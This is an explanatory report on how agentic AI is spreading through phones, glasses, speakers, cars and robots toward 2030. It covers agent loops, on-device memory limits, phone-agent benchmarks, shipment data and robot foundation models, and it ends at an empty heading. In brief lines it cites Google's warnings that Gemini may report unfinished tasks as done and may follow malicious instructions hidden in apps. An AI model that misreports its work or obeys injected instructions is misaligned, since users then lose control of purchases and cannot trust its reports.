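# Agentic AI in smart devices and robots by 2030: how it could spread, how soon, and with what political consequences

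## What would it mean for agentic AI to be pervasive in devices and robots by 2030?

Agentic AI carries out tasks, whereas a chatbot only answers questions about them. An AI agent pursues a goal by planning, acting through tools or a body, checking the result and continuing. Agents first became common on company servers and in web browsers. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) catalogued 30 widely used agents at the end of 2025. Of these, 25 were chat applications or business workflow tools, and only five worked mainly through a browser, a computer or a phone. During 2026 Google and several phone makers began building agents into the phone itself, while robotics companies have been combining general-purpose AI models with robots.

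If agents spread through phones, glasses, cars, drones and robots, the effects will reach well beyond consumer electronics. A company whose agent shops and books for millions of people gains influence over what they buy. A machine that does manual work competes with people who do it for wages, and armies and police forces may want it too. How much of this could happen by 2030 depends partly on what "pervasive" means, because a technology can be widespread and still do very little.

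### From answering to acting

If someone asks a chatbot how to get a taxi to the airport, it gives instructions, and the person then has to open an app, type the address, compare fares and order the car. An agent operates the app for them. Gemini, Google's AI assistant, does this on some Android phones through a feature called screen automation. In *Gemini ran my errands on the Pixel 10*, Singh (2026) asked it for rides to the airport and asked whether prices looked unusually high. Gemini went through the same Uber screens that a passenger would and reported the fares for different types of car, none of which included surge pricing.

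An agent works in a loop of perceiving, planning, acting and checking. A phone agent perceives by taking screenshots, as Google (2026) discloses in its privacy notice for Gemini, and picking out the address box, the list of cars and the buttons. It plans by turning the request into an ordered set of steps. Gemini may first ask for missing details and then show its plan for approval, according to Google's help page *Ask Gemini to handle your multi-step tasks in select Android apps*. The agent acts through ordinary scrolls, taps and typing. Li, in *Gemini automation on Pixel 10, S26 can book rides and place orders*, describes Gemini entering the location, picking a type of ride and setting the pickup time.

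Each action changes the screen, so the agent has to compare the new screen with the goal. If the app has put the pickup point on the wrong side of the station, a good check catches the error and the agent plans again. A recorded sequence of taps has no such check and fails as soon as the app's designers move a button. Agents also make mistakes in checking that are hard to notice, and Google warns that Gemini may report a task as done when it is not. When the ride is ready to book, Gemini returns control to the passenger, who confirms the order.

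There is no agreed definition of an agent. Australian Government guidance describes a cycle of perceiving, reasoning and acting. The OECD's *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is* reserves "agentic AI" for several coordinated agents that work over long periods, whereas Staufer and colleagues also apply it to single products. Their criteria are more useful for sorting products. An agent must work with little oversight and break a broad goal into steps, which in practice means using a tool at least three times without step-by-step instructions. It must also be able to change something outside the conversation and adapt to new tasks. A chatbot that explains taxis falls short because it changes nothing outside the conversation, and a thermostat falls short because it does only one thing, although it senses and acts. Gemini's ride booking comes much closer to meeting the criteria,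 but it works only in selected apps.

At the end of 2026, consumer agents such as Google's Tasks feature can phone businesses, schedule appointments and make purchases (Steele, *Gemini can now handle task requests for free*, 2026). Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues found that AI capabilities on work relevant to AI research are rising so fast that they are becoming harder to measure (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). Agents remain weaker where success depends on judgment. When AI models designed evaluations for METR, the nonprofit behind those measurements, its staff found none of them useful (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026).

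### What runs on the device and what runs in the cloud

An agent "in" a phone usually runs only partly on the phone. In the taxi example, the ride app runs on the phone, inside a virtual window that keeps Gemini away from the rest of the device, but Li reports that Google processes the window's contents on remote servers. The phone therefore supplies the app, the screen and the taps, while the servers do the heavy interpretation. Presumably a phone that loses its connection halfway through the booking also loses most of the agent. A large advantage for Google is that it can improve the agent by changing the model on its servers, without touching the phone's hardware.

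Chip and device makers had hoped to move more of this work onto the device. In *Agents at the Edge*, a presentation for the market research firm IDC, Mainelli and Ma (2026) concede that the first wave of AI hardware shifted little of it. Software developers largely ignored the new chips, and cloud models remained far better than those on the device. Mainelli and Ma now expect the device to handle continuous perception and coordinate the task, while passing hard reasoning to the cloud. This seems a sensible guess, because the sensors and the owner's permissions are already on the device, though some of IDC's clients have an interest in its being true.

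Robots need a stricter division between local and remote computing. Stanford University (2026) gives the example of a workplace arm that has to stop very quickly when it detects a person nearby. A remote server can choose which box the arm moves next, but it would be unwise to make the emergency stop wait for a reply over the network.

### Three routes of spread

Agents can reach people through an update to a device they already own, through a new device they have to buy, or through a machine that moves and handles things.

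Spreading agentic AI through software updates faces the fewest obstacles. Once a developer has written the software, another copy costs almost nothing, and people already carry connected phones that can run it. Google launched screen automation in the United States and Korea in March 2026. *Google's Gemini can now use food and ride apps* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Google had added the UK, India and Japan by November. Some of the phones that received the feature were the previous year's models. But Google still restricts it to recent premium phones, so its spread is limited by the number of suitable phones in use, which is much smaller than the total number of phones.

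The purchase route covers devices that people have to buy, such as smart glasses, or a newer phone for someone whose old one does not qualify. A factory has to make the device, and a person has to decide it is worth the money. People who are content with what they have may wait years, so the pace of adoption tends to depend on how often people replace their devices.

The machine route involves embodied AI, which senses and acts in the physical world through a machine such as a robot, car or drone. Stanford University notes that robotics and AI do not always go together, and Epoch AI, a research institute, describes factory arms that weld the same joint on a car frame thousands of times. Counting every industrial robot as embodied AI would badly overstate how far the technology has spread.

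This route can't be as fast as an update because developers can copy software almost instantly, while workers must assemble each robot from real components, as Denain and Rivière (2026) note in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a study for Epoch AI. They estimate that even with unlimited money, a new factory takes at least six to nine months in China and two years or more in most Western countries. Buyers still have work to do after delivery. Liu (2026), in *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag*, lists capital spending, safety certification, integration into the site, maintenance and the redesign of work around the machine. Mistakes are also more serious, because a robot that falls onto a child may cause harm that can't be reversed, unlike a wrongly booked taxi, which a passenger can cancel.

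Drones can spread faster than humanoids, which are robots with a roughly human shape, because drone makers can expand without purpose-built factories. Denain and Rivière's estimates leave out the possibility that capable robots will help build more robots. That could eventually speed up the machine route a great deal, but only after manufacturers have produced many capable robots by slower means.

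The routes also combine. The number of robots grows slowly, but those already in use may gain new abilities quickly because, as Liu points out, better models can reach them through software updates. A thousand suitable robots in a warehouse might all improve in a week, provided their hands and sensors are good enough for the new tasks.

### Counting machines

Much confusion about robots comes from mixing up two quantities. Shipments are the units that makers deliver in a period, whether or not anyone uses them. The installed base is the number of units in existence and in working order at a given time. The two are linked by a simple formula:

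next year's installed base = this year's installed base × (1 − retirement rate) + shipments

Suppose households own 1,000,000 home robots, 10% of them wear out or break during the year, and makers ship 300,000 new ones. The installed base a year later is 1,000,000 × 0.9 + 300,000 = 1,200,000, so shipments of 300,000 add only 200,000 robots. If shipments and the 10% retirement rate stay the same, the base grows more slowly each year as it approaches 3,000,000, the level at which annual retirements would equal shipments.

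Industrial robots show the same gap between yearly sales and units in use on a large scale. The International Federation of Robotics, the industry's trade body, reports in *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026) that factories installed more than 600,000 units in 2025 and that the number in operation rose 9% to 5 million. Under the formula, those figures imply that about 4% of the earlier stock left service during the year. Accurate headlines about yearly sales and robots in use can therefore differ by a factor of eight.

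Growth needs a third term. The doubling time is the time in which a growing quantity doubles, and if it stays constant:

output after t years = initial output × 2^(t / doubling time)

A hypothetical manufacturer that builds 10,000 robots a year would build 160,000 a year after four years if its output doubled every year (10,000 × 2^4). It would build 2,560,000 a year if output doubled every six months (10,000 × 2^8), which is 64 times the 40,000 it would build if output doubled every two years (10,000 × 2^2).

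Readers of a 2030 forecast should ask where its doubling time came from and why it should last. Output can double quickly when it is tiny, so Denain and Rivière distrust the recent six-month doubling time for humanoids.

The second formula gives yearly output, which the first converts into machines in service. In the one-year case, the maker builds 10,000, 20,000, 40,000, 80,000 and then 160,000 robots. Ignoring retirements, 310,000 are then in service, more than half of them built in the final year. When the number of robots grows this fast, most of them are new, and their owners have had little time to learn how they wear or fail.

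### Four tests of "pervasive"

A claim that agents will be everywhere by 2030 could mean that companies have sold many capable-looking devices, that people own many working ones, that the devices can do a given task, or that people regularly have them do it unsupervised. Shipments measure sales and the installed base measures ownership, but neither shows what the devices do in daily use.

Epoch AI measures ability on a scale that runs from skills shown in a laboratory under severe constraints, through reliable laboratory performance and limited pilots, to production deployment, where a system has proven economic value and meets the safety and quality standards of its field. A video of a robot folding a shirt could come from any of these stages. To describe supervision, Staufer and colleagues draw on a ladder based on the user's role as operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer.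 Observers come closest to not supervising, but they still watch the system.

An AI can be capable of a task but far too unreliable to do it unsupervised. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) defines METR's best-known measure, the 50% time horizon, as the time people need for software tasks that an AI solves with 50% probability. Succeeding half the time is evidence of ability, but few people would let such a system use their bank card unsupervised. Longer tasks also give an agent more chances to fail. If a booking takes ten steps and each succeeds 95% of the time, an illustrative agent that never corrects itself completes only about 60% of bookings. At 99% per step, it completes about 90%. Checking and retrying can recover some of the failures, which is why the last part of the loop matters so much.

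A Pixel 10 with screen automation passes the test of sales but fails the test of unsupervised use. People have bought the phone, and in Singh's trial it found the airport rides competently, though grocery and coffee orders took some back-and-forth. But in the footnote to its launch announcement, *Let Gemini handle your multi-step daily tasks on Android* (2026), Google tells users to "Supervise closely, interrupt when needed," which makes the owner at most an approver on the ladder of roles. Google also warns that Gemini might buy something without permission or follow malicious instructions hidden in an app, and holds the user responsible for the result.

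Denain and Rivière judge that most humanoid robots on the market cannot do much useful work, and that buyers want them mainly for research or marketing. Sales and ownership figures can therefore include robots that are only on display.

Unsupervised use matters most for the effects on work and power. A supervised phone agent can still save time, because its owner needs only a few seconds to approve a checkout screen. But if a worker has to stand beside a robot all day, supervising it takes about as many hours as the robot could save.

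## How do AI agents get into phones, glasses and home devices, and how far have they got?

Phone operating systems normally keep apps apart, so a taxi app cannot read what a banking app shows. Google and ByteDance, the Chinese company that created TikTok, have got round this with system-level agents, which are built into a device's operating system and have access to its apps, screen and personal data. These agents can operate an app by reading the screen and tapping, or by calling a function that the app's developer has written for other software to use.

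### One taxi request, two methods

Ma (2026), in *Doubao consumer launch puts system-level AI agents in focus*, relays ByteDance's own example of a request to its assistant, Doubao. A user says "Book me a car to the office", and Doubao confirms the usual address, chooses a type of car and starts the order.

An agent that works through the screen does this with the same loop of screenshots and taps as Gemini. Alibaba's *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report* (2026) sets out the procedure for a rival agent. At each step the model computes:

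(reasoning, action) = model(instruction, current screenshot, history of earlier steps)

The action comes from a short list that includes tapping a given point, typing, dragging, waiting and asking the user. For the taxi, it might be a tap at the coordinates of the destination box. When the model doesn't need to see the result of each action, it can send several together.

In principle this works with any app that a person can use, and the taxi company doesn't have to do anything. But the agent depends on how the screen looks. *AndroidReality* (Liu, Da and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open-source agents on the 116 tasks of a standard test, adding larger fonts, rotated screens, pop-ups and delays. All eight did worse, by 13 to 36 percentage points. When the layout changed, agents often tapped where they had learned to expect a button, missed, and tapped the same place again. Some closed pop-ups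 cleanly, while others used up most of their steps working through the dialog. Delayed or lost taps did the least damage because the agents simply tried again, though repeating a delayed tap on the order button might book a second taxi.

An agent that calls functions doesn't need to look at the screen. A taxi company publishes a function such as request_ride(pickup, destination, car_type), the model fills in the three values, and the app returns a price and a waiting time. Apple's framework for such functions is App Intents, and Android's is AppFunctions. One call replaces a dozen taps and still works if the user switches to a larger font. However, the agent can do only what the developer's functions allow. If the function has no field for a second stop, the agent can't add one, even if the app has a button for it. Mistakes may also be harder to notice, because the passenger doesn't see a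 map. If the phone still has an old office address, the passenger may not spot the error unless the agent asks for confirmation.

Each company must also consent to agents using its app's functions. StepFun, a Shanghai start-up, says it has "deep partnerships" with the payment service Alipay and the ride-hailing company Didi for its own agent phone, according to The Straits Times' *Pocket-size AI* (2026). The American start-up Brain Technologies sells a phone in Japan that connects with a handful of apps, but at a demonstration in April the phone often failed to carry out requests. Doubao combines simulated taps with whatever tools are available, and agents seem likely to keep working this way for some years.

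### What fits on the phone

Agents have so far done most of their work in the cloud, as Blanchard complained in *AI-Capable Devices Slow to Deliver on Cloudless Agentic AI Experiences* (2025), and the main reason is probably memory. A model's parameters are the numbers it learned in training, and to run at a reasonable speed it needs all of them in the phone's working memory:

memory in gigabytes ≈ parameters in billions × bits per parameter ÷ 8

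Engineers often compress a model's parameters to 4 bits each. Even then, the main version of Qwen-UI-Agent, with 27 billion parameters, needs 13.5 GB of memory. The 5,999-yuan version of the NaviX Ultra, which the phone maker Nubia built around Doubao, has 12 GB, according to TechNode's *Nubia NaviX Ultra, the second-generation Doubao Phone, launches from RMB 5,999* (2026). Android and the open apps need a good part of that.

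A model with 4 billion parameters needs only 2 GB of memory, but small agents have so far performed much worse. In Alibaba's test on live phones, two agents of that size from other developers completed 53.5% and 31.3% of the tasks, against 92.2% for the 27-billion-parameter agent. Size only partly explains the gap, because a 32-billion-parameter agent completed just 32.4%. Better training could therefore make local agents useful before phones gain much memory.

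Speed and battery life are further limits. To produce each token (a word or part of one), the phone has to read every parameter in use from memory, which takes time and power. If the memory delivers 75 GB a second, a plausible figure for an expensive phone, a 13.5 GB model produces five or six tokens a second at best. A step with 100 tokens of reasoning takes about 18 seconds at that speed. One of Alibaba's demonstrations, a search for a popular café across three apps, took 27 steps, which would mean about eight minutes of continuous computing. Another version of Qwen-UI-Agent has 35 billion parameters but uses only 3 billion for each token. It could run about nine times as fast but would still take up 17.5 GB of memory.

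Rising memory prices are making this worse, because local models need more memory while phone makers are trying to use less. Memory costs have risen about 350% from a year earlier, according to IDC's *Global Smartphone Shipments Drop Record High of 22% in Q3 2026* (2026). Phone makers have responded partly by cutting the memory in their phones, according to Counterpoint Research figures in IANS's *Global smartphone shipments projected to fall 14 pc in 2026* (2026).

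Work with personal data tends to stay on the phone. Samsung's Galaxy S25 combined the cloud-based Gemini with a local system that learns from the owner's data. Doubao's consumer version searches photos, messages and notes locally, according to TechNode's *Doubao Phone Assistant launches consumer version with beta phone controls* (2026). A small model can find a message much more easily than it can plan a task across several apps.

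### Which phones have agents

ByteDance released a preview of Doubao's phone assistant in December 2025 on a Nubia prototype, which sold out fast. Within days Alibaba, Tencent and JD.com restricted the assistant's access to their apps, and ByteDance stopped it from operating the phone in some situations, including payments. The consumer version followed on 14 September 2026, and the NaviX Ultra went on sale two days later, with phone operation still in beta.

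ByteDance and Nubia describe tasks of several hundred steps that last tens of minutes, but tests by Chinese media after the launch found that the assistant could do less. 快科技's *豆包手机NaviX Ultra实测* (2026) reports that it could operate ByteDance's own apps but could not shop on Taobao or JD.com. Yicai Global's *WeChat, Taobao, Honor of Kings Among 151 Apps to Reject Doubao Phone* (2026) reports that 151 apps had refused it permission by mid-October. More than 370,000 people had reserved the phone on JD.com's store, which indicates real interest, though they may not all buy it. Ma Jihua, a telecom analyst, told the Global Times that Doubao was "more of an enhancement to the existing smartphone experience" than something that could reshape the industry.

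China Economic Review's *Chinese phone makers integrate agentic AI into new models* (2026) reports that in the same month, Oppo, Vivo and Honor unveiled operating systems rebuilt around agents. At developer conferences, each promised a phone that anticipates its owner's needs and carries out tasks across apps, but Kiranjeet Kaur, an analyst at IDC, had said in July that agents' performance was still often patchy. Google's screen automation had reached five countries by November, though only on recent premium phones.

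Apple is behind because its assistant, Siri, still answers one request at a time, even though Apple has rebuilt it on Google's Gemini models. Mark Gurman of Bloomberg reported in November that Apple could make Siri work "more like an agent" as early as 2027. Gizchina's *Apple Plans Agent Siri for 2027, China Waits* (2026) points out that the report rests on unnamed sources and that Apple has announced nothing. Users in China will probably wait longer, because the AI features Apple plans to launch there in December don't include the new Siri.

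Some agents don't need to operate the phone's screen. In September OpenAI launched Dots, agents that run continuously on a cloud computer with its own web browser, much like Meta's Muse. OpenAI says they connect to more than 4,000 apps. People use the phone mainly to give these agents instructions and read the results, so an old phone should work nearly as well as a new one. However, the agents can't easily reach services that exist only as phone apps.

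### OpenAI's own devices

OpenAI nevertheless wants its own hardware. It bought io Products, former Apple designer Jony Ive's start-up, for $6.5 billion. Ive and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said at one point that they did not want to build a device with a screen. Most of what is known about the products comes from press reports and analysts' claims, and MacRumors' *OpenAI's First Devices* collects these.

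The reports describe a portable speaker with a camera and no screen, priced at $200 to $300. OpenAI aimed to release it in 2026, but the expected date has slipped to early 2027.

The phone, by contrast, is now expected earlier. Ming-Chi Kuo, an analyst who follows the suppliers of Apple and other companies, described it in April as an "AI agent phone". He first forecast mass production in 2028, then moved the date to the first half of 2027, citing OpenAI's planned stock market listing and growing competition. Kuo argues that OpenAI can offer a complete agent only if it controls both the operating system and the hardware. Doubao's trouble with other companies' apps suggests that even this may not be enough.

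Kuo also estimates that OpenAI could ship around 30 million phones in 2027 and 2028 combined if development stays on track. OpenAI has not released the phone, and Gurman thinks Apple's lawsuit over alleged theft of trade secrets may already be slowing the work. Even if Kuo is right, 30 million is less than 12% of the phones that all makers shipped in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

### How often phone agents succeed

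AndroidWorld has been the standard test of phone agents for several years. It gives an agent 116 tasks on a simulated Android phone, and a program checks whether the phone ends up in the right state. The leading agents now complete about four in five tasks. *HyMobileAgent* (2026) reports that the agent of that name scored 82.6% on AndroidWorld but only 42.0% on its developers' own test, which uses real phones.

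Harder tests have followed. MobileWorld, also a simulation, has longer tasks that often cross several apps. Alibaba's MobileWorld-Real uses live phones with real accounts and changing content. Its 409 tasks cover 104 Chinese apps. The AndroidWorld scores in the table come from *HyMobileAgent* and, for GUI-Owl, from *Beyond the GUI Paradigm* (2026). The other scores come from Alibaba.

| Agent | AndroidWorld | MobileWorld | MobileWorld-Real |
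|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 | 80.2% | 58.1% | 86.2% |
| UI-Venus 1.5 (30 billion parameters) | 77.6% | 17.1% | 33.0% |
| GUI-Owl 1.5 (32 billion parameters) | 69.3% | 43.9% | 32.4% |

UI-Venus scores almost as high as Gemini on AndroidWorld, but Gemini completes more than twice as many tasks on live phones. UI-Venus and GUI-Owl are specialised phone agents that their developers probably tuned to conditions like AndroidWorld's, whereas a large general model copes better with unfamiliar screens. A high AndroidWorld score is therefore weak evidence that an agent would be useful on a real phone.

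Qwen-UI-Agent leads both of the harder tests, with 82.1% on MobileWorld and 92.2% on MobileWorld-Real. 

Real owners would probably see a lower success rate, because Alibaba leaves out runs that fail through CAPTCHAs, expired logins or network faults, all of which owners would have to deal with. The agent can also hand logins and payments back to the user. Five AI models judge each run by majority vote. Their verdicts matched those of human experts on 92.8% of a 666-run sample, so judging errors are about as common as the agent's reported failures.

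Alibaba also trained the agent on more than 100 physical phones with over 150 apps. It kept the test tasks out of training, but the agent may still have practised in many of the same apps. *Same Tasks, Different Apps* (2026) describes how to check for this by giving an agent the same task in a different app of the same type and measuring how much its success rate changes. For example, an agent that has learned only one taxi app would do badly in another.

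Long tasks remain difficult for agents. *APPSim-Bench* (2026) groups tasks by the number of steps a person needs. GPT-5 completed 43.6% of those with up to five steps, 31.4% of those with six to ten, and 14.1% of longer ones. A constant success rate of 85% per step would produce a similar decline, since 0.85^5 is 44% and 0.85^12 is 14%. Gemini 3 Pro did best on the longest tasks, completing 33.3%.

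*OS-Omni* (November 2026) tested nine newer models on 300 tasks across phones and computers. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest average, 68.5%, compared with 77.3% for people. The three leading models beat the human average on Linux, an operating system popular with programmers, but on the iPhone's operating system the best model was 33.5 percentage points below the human average. Progress on computers has evidently not carried over fully to phones, and Apple may need to do more than adopt a better model.

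### Glasses, speakers and cars

Sales of smart glasses have grown faster than those of any other new device for AI assistants in these figures, though from a small base. *Smart Glasses Surge* (Ubrani, 2026) reports that makers shipped about 2.25 million pairs without displays in the first quarter of 2026, 167% more than a year earlier. They shipped 2.7 million in all of 2024.

Research firms report very different growth rates. Counterpoint reports that shipments of AI glasses rose 263% in the first half of 2026 (Tang (2026), *Global AI Glasses Shipments Surge 263% YoY in H1 2026*). IDC counts 3.547 million units of "smart eyewear" in the second quarter, up only 35.3%, according to TechNode's *Global smart eyewear shipments grow 35.3% in Q2* (2026). The firms presumably differ mostly because they define the category differently. IDC's may include bulky headsets, whose sales have been falling,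 and Meta raised its headset prices in April to cover the cost of memory, according to IDC's *Augmented and Virtual Reality Headsets Market Insights* (2026).

The AI glasses market depends heavily on Meta. Glasses without displays made up 96% of the AI glasses Counterpoint counted, and Meta made 94% of those without displays, according to Horne's *The smart glasses market has more than doubled in the last year* (2026). In China, where Meta is weaker, growth in sales of AI glasses and headsets slowed from 108% in the first quarter to 10% in the third, when buyers took only 240,000 units, according to figures from the research firm CINNO reported in 观点网's *CINNO·XResearch：三季度国内消费级AI/AR设备销量24.0万台 同比增长10%* (2026). Public unease about cameras could slow sales elsewhere too, and face recognition would increase that unease.

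Glasses suit an agent because their cameras and microphones can pick up what the wearer sees and hears. But many owners may want only the camera and the headphones. Blanchard found in 2025 that the glasses on sale had essentially the same features as those sold 18 to 24 months earlier.

Home speakers can get AI agents through software updates. Amazon announced in February 2025 that Alexa+, a rebuilt version of its assistant that can book rides through partner services, would run on most of the Echo speakers people already owned. OpenAI has no speakers in homes to update, so it will have to sell new ones.

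Blanchard expected cars to overtake phones in running AI agents locally, because cars have more room and power for a computer and their less reliable connection gives more reason not to depend on a remote one. The evidence at the time was mixed. Carmakers had improved navigation and spoken commands, but in one demonstration the system failed to produce the picture a driver was supposed to ask for, a dog on a skateboard.

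### Dearer phones slow purchases but not updates

Phone makers shipped 255.3 million smartphones in the third quarter of 2026, according to the research firm IDC. That is 22% fewer than a year earlier and the steepest fall IDC has recorded. Omdia, another research firm, counts 254.7 million, a fall of 20%. AI is a large part of the cause, because chip makers prioritize memory for AI servers, which earns them more. As phone prices rise, many people keep their old phones longer. IDC expects no recovery before 2028, and Counterpoint forecasts a further 6% fall in 2027.

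Oppo, one of the makers that rebuilt its system around agents, shipped 39% fewer phones, according to the Omdia figures in Semiconductor Today's *Smartphone shipments fall 20% year-on-year in Q3*. Samsung's shipments fell only 5% and Apple's held steady. Expensive phones are selling better than cheap ones, which helps agents that need a premium phone to spread, but only among richer buyers.

Suppose 20 of every 100 phones in use can run an agent, and in a normal year owners replace 25 of the others with phones that can. The number that can run an agent rises to 45. If sales fall by 22%, it rises only to 39.5. An update that extends the agent to 30 of the older phones adds those 30 at once, however few new phones people buy.

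Such updates depend on the companies. Google's servers already do most of the processing for screen automation, so many phones outside its premium list could probably run it if Google chose to support them. But older phones eventually stop receiving updates, so a long enough slump would slow this route too.

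## What can robots run by general AI models do reliably?

Unlike a phone agent, a robot that handles objects has to cope with weight, friction and things that break. For decades engineers avoided most of this difficulty by programming each industrial robot for one job in one place. Researchers are now replacing those programs with robot foundation models, large models trained on broad data and then adapted to control robots in many tasks. Robots that use them already do some repetitive jobs in laundries and warehouses, but are still unreliable at most household chores, largely because small changes in their surroundings can make them fail.

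### From camera image to movement

The most common type is the vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and a verbal instruction into movements. Suppose someone asks a robot to put a mug in the dishwasher. In the standard design, which Kadam and Parsa (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action Models*, set out in a survey of 89 works, the model receives images from one or more cameras, the instruction, and readings of the robot's own position. It returns a short sequence of movements, called an action chunk:

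next few movements = model(camera images, instruction, robot's position)

The robot's motors carry out one chunk of movements, and the model computes the next chunk from new pictures, much as a phone agent chooses its next action from new screenshots.

Physical Intelligence, an American start-up that develops some of the leading models, found that delicate work needs up to 50 motor commands a second, whereas large models often manage only a few computations a second. Sending commands in chunks of 25 keeps the arm moving for half a second while the computer works out the next chunk. Each predicted movement is also slightly wrong, so a robot can drift into positions that its training examples never covered, where its predictions get worse. Chunks limit this drift because the robot makes fewer separate decisions. The drawback is that the robot may be acting on an image that is half a second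 old, which matters if a mug it is holding starts to slip.

Google's RT-2, the first model of this type, produced its movements as text. Newer models usually add a smaller network that generates smooth movements directly. For example, Physical Intelligence's π0.7 combines a 4-billion-parameter language model with an 860-million-parameter "action expert", according to The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included*.

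Most of these models use only the current images. A robot that has added detergent and closed the dishwasher door may therefore be unable to tell that it has done so. In March 2026 Physical Intelligence presented a memory system for tasks longer than ten minutes.

### How a robot model learns

Training starts from a model that has already learned from images and text on the web. It can recognise a mug, but hardly anyone has written down how to move an arm to pick one up, so developers teach this through demonstrations. A person controls the robot remotely (teleoperation), for example with a headset and hand controllers, while a computer records the images and movements. The model then learns to predict what the operator did.

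Demonstrations take a long time to record. Physical Intelligence trained π0, its first general model, on about 10,000 hours of robot data, which is about five years of full-time work for one operator. Developers therefore look for data that is easier to collect. Kadam and Parsa report that Nvidia's GR00T N1.7 used 20,000 hours of first-person human video, and that Alibaba's Qwen-VLA used 7.2 million simulated examples. A simulated robot can practise without breaking anything, but simulators reproduce grasping less faithfully than movement through a room.

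Robot data seems to be the hardest kind of training data to replace. Physical Intelligence trained versions of its π0.5 model with different kinds of data left out, and found that data from other robots and places was important for success in unfamiliar homes. Web data helped mainly with objects missing from the robot data, and its effect on overall success was not statistically significant.

The last stage adapts the model to a particular robot or task, usually with more demonstrations. Some developers then let the robot practise. Physical Intelligence's method, RECAP, combines demonstrations, the robot's own attempts and corrections from experts. It also estimates how much better or worse than expected each action turned out. The company tried it on folding laundry, making espresso and assembling boxes. On the hardest of these tasks, RECAP more than doubled output and roughly halved the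 failure rate.

### Planning above the movements

A language model can split a task such as "clean the kitchen" into short instructions for the robot model, such as "pick up the mug". It sends one instruction at a time and uses new images to choose the next one.

For *π0.7* (2026), for example, Physical Intelligence asked a robot to cook a sweet potato in an air fryer, a task for which the company had collected no demonstrations. The robot completed part of the task after a few false starts. It did much better when a person talked it through each step. The company then used those spoken instructions to train a planner that could issue them by itself, and no one had to steer the robot's arms at any point.

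General language models are getting better at supervising robot models. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, tested them in this role and found that newer ones are better at recognising when a proposed action will fail. Adding a supervisor still lowers performance on tasks the robot model can already do alone, but the strongest supervisors bring a net improvement on tasks it can't.

The main alternative to a vision-language-action model is a world-action model, which is built on a model that generates video. It predicts how the scene will look over the next moments, along with the movements that lead there. Video shows how things fall, slide and fold, which captions leave out. DreamZero, a world-action model with 14 billion parameters, learned from only about 500 hours of varied robot data. In its developers' tests on unfamiliar tasks and in unfamiliar places, it made more than twice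 the average progress of leading vision-language-action models. However, world-action models are weaker at following and reasoning about language, and they need a lot of computing power. DreamZero's developers had to make it 38 times faster to control a robot at about seven computations a second. The Norwegian-American company 1X uses a world model in its home robot, NEO. The two approaches are also merging. For example, the vision-language-action model π0.7 uses a small world model to generate a picture of what each step should achieve.

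### Epoch AI's assessment

*Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026), a report for Epoch AI, grades 14 tasks on its five-level scale. It covers tasks that matter economically, draw on skills useful elsewhere, and have enough demonstrations or deployments to judge. For each task, it assesses the best robot of any shape on reliability, speed, cost and ability to cope with new conditions. It excludes robots that follow a script or depend on an operator.

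| Level | What it requires | Tasks at this level in February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Early research | Only fragments of the task shown | Assembling IKEA furniture, cooking simple meals |
| Significant limits in the lab | Skills shown under severe constraints | Connecting cables inside a PC, inserting small objects, watering plants, cleaning a kitchen, taking out the trash |
| Validated in the lab | Most skills shown with reasonable reliability | Sorting packages, folding laundry, tidying a bedroom |
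| Pilot deployment | Real use in a limited area or role | Carrying a person through a building, delivering food |
| Production deployment | Proven economic value at the required safety and quality | Picking varied items in a warehouse, inspecting underwater sites |

All three navigation tasks (moving a person, delivering food and underwater inspection) had reached real use, compared with only one of the 11 industrial and household tasks, warehouse picking. Navigation is easier because small errors matter less. A robot can cross a room 10 cm off course without harm, but if its hand is 10 cm off when it reaches for a glass, it misses the glass or knocks it over. Navigation also involves few contact forces for the robot to manage.

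These 14 tasks probably make robots look somewhat more capable than they are, because each task needed enough demonstrations to be included and companies tend to film what their robots do best. The videos can also mislead viewers about whether a person is steering the robot. Token Runner's *Who's Holding the Controller?* (2026) checked ten videos from robot makers in October. Three, all from the American company Figure, stated that the robot was acting autonomously, five gave no indication, and none disclosed when a person was steering.

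### Reliability in the warehouse, on the conveyor and in the kitchen

Amazon's Vulcan, a fixed arm that takes items from storage pods and stows them in compartments, is the best example of a robot that handles objects reliably. It adjusts its grip for a book or a bag of sweets, and works at close to human speed on each operation. Roboticists told Rivière and Denain that warehouse systems of this kind succeed more than 99% of the time, and possibly 99.9%. But Amazon has arranged the workplace around the arm, which operates in an area without people, and a worker steps in when Vulcan can't handle an item.

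Figure has shown an uncut hour of video of a humanoid sorting packages on a conveyor belt, which is much better evidence than the usual short clip. The robot turned boxes to expose their barcodes and flattened plastic packages for a scanner. Figure claimed about 95% accuracy. The robot was roughly four times slower than an average worker, and the demonstration did not include unfamiliar types of package. At 95% accuracy, a warehouse handling 10,000 packages a day would have 500 errors to correct.

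Reliability was lower still on tasks chosen to be difficult. In September 2025 the roboticist Benjie Holson proposed 15 everyday challenges for humanoids, including using a key, washing a greasy pan and making a peanut butter sandwich. Within about three months Physical Intelligence had completed 11 of them, according to Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*. The company adapted its existing model to each task, usually with less than nine hours of new data. Physical Intelligence's *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025) reports an average success rate of 52% and average progress of 72%. If a success counts as 100% progress, the failed attempts averaged about 40%. A comparison model without training on robots completed none of the tasks, which is strong evidence that broad robot training helps.

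Stanford's AI Index put robots' failure rate on household tasks at about 88%, according to *Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate* (Ticong, 2026). Physical Intelligence had collected demonstrations of each of its tasks beforehand, which probably explains part of the difference between its results and that figure. A success rate for household robots means little without the list of tasks and the amount of practice.

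How reliably robots fold laundry depends heavily on the items. Robots from DYNA Robotics folded more than 200,000 towels for ten commercial clients in three months, and 99% passed the quality check. Physical Intelligence's robots succeeded 95% of the time with T-shirts and shorts but 75% with harder items such as jeans. A hotel that sends out thousands of identical towels can use a folding robot now, but a family's mixed laundry is much harder for robots to handle.

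### Why transfer matters more than speed

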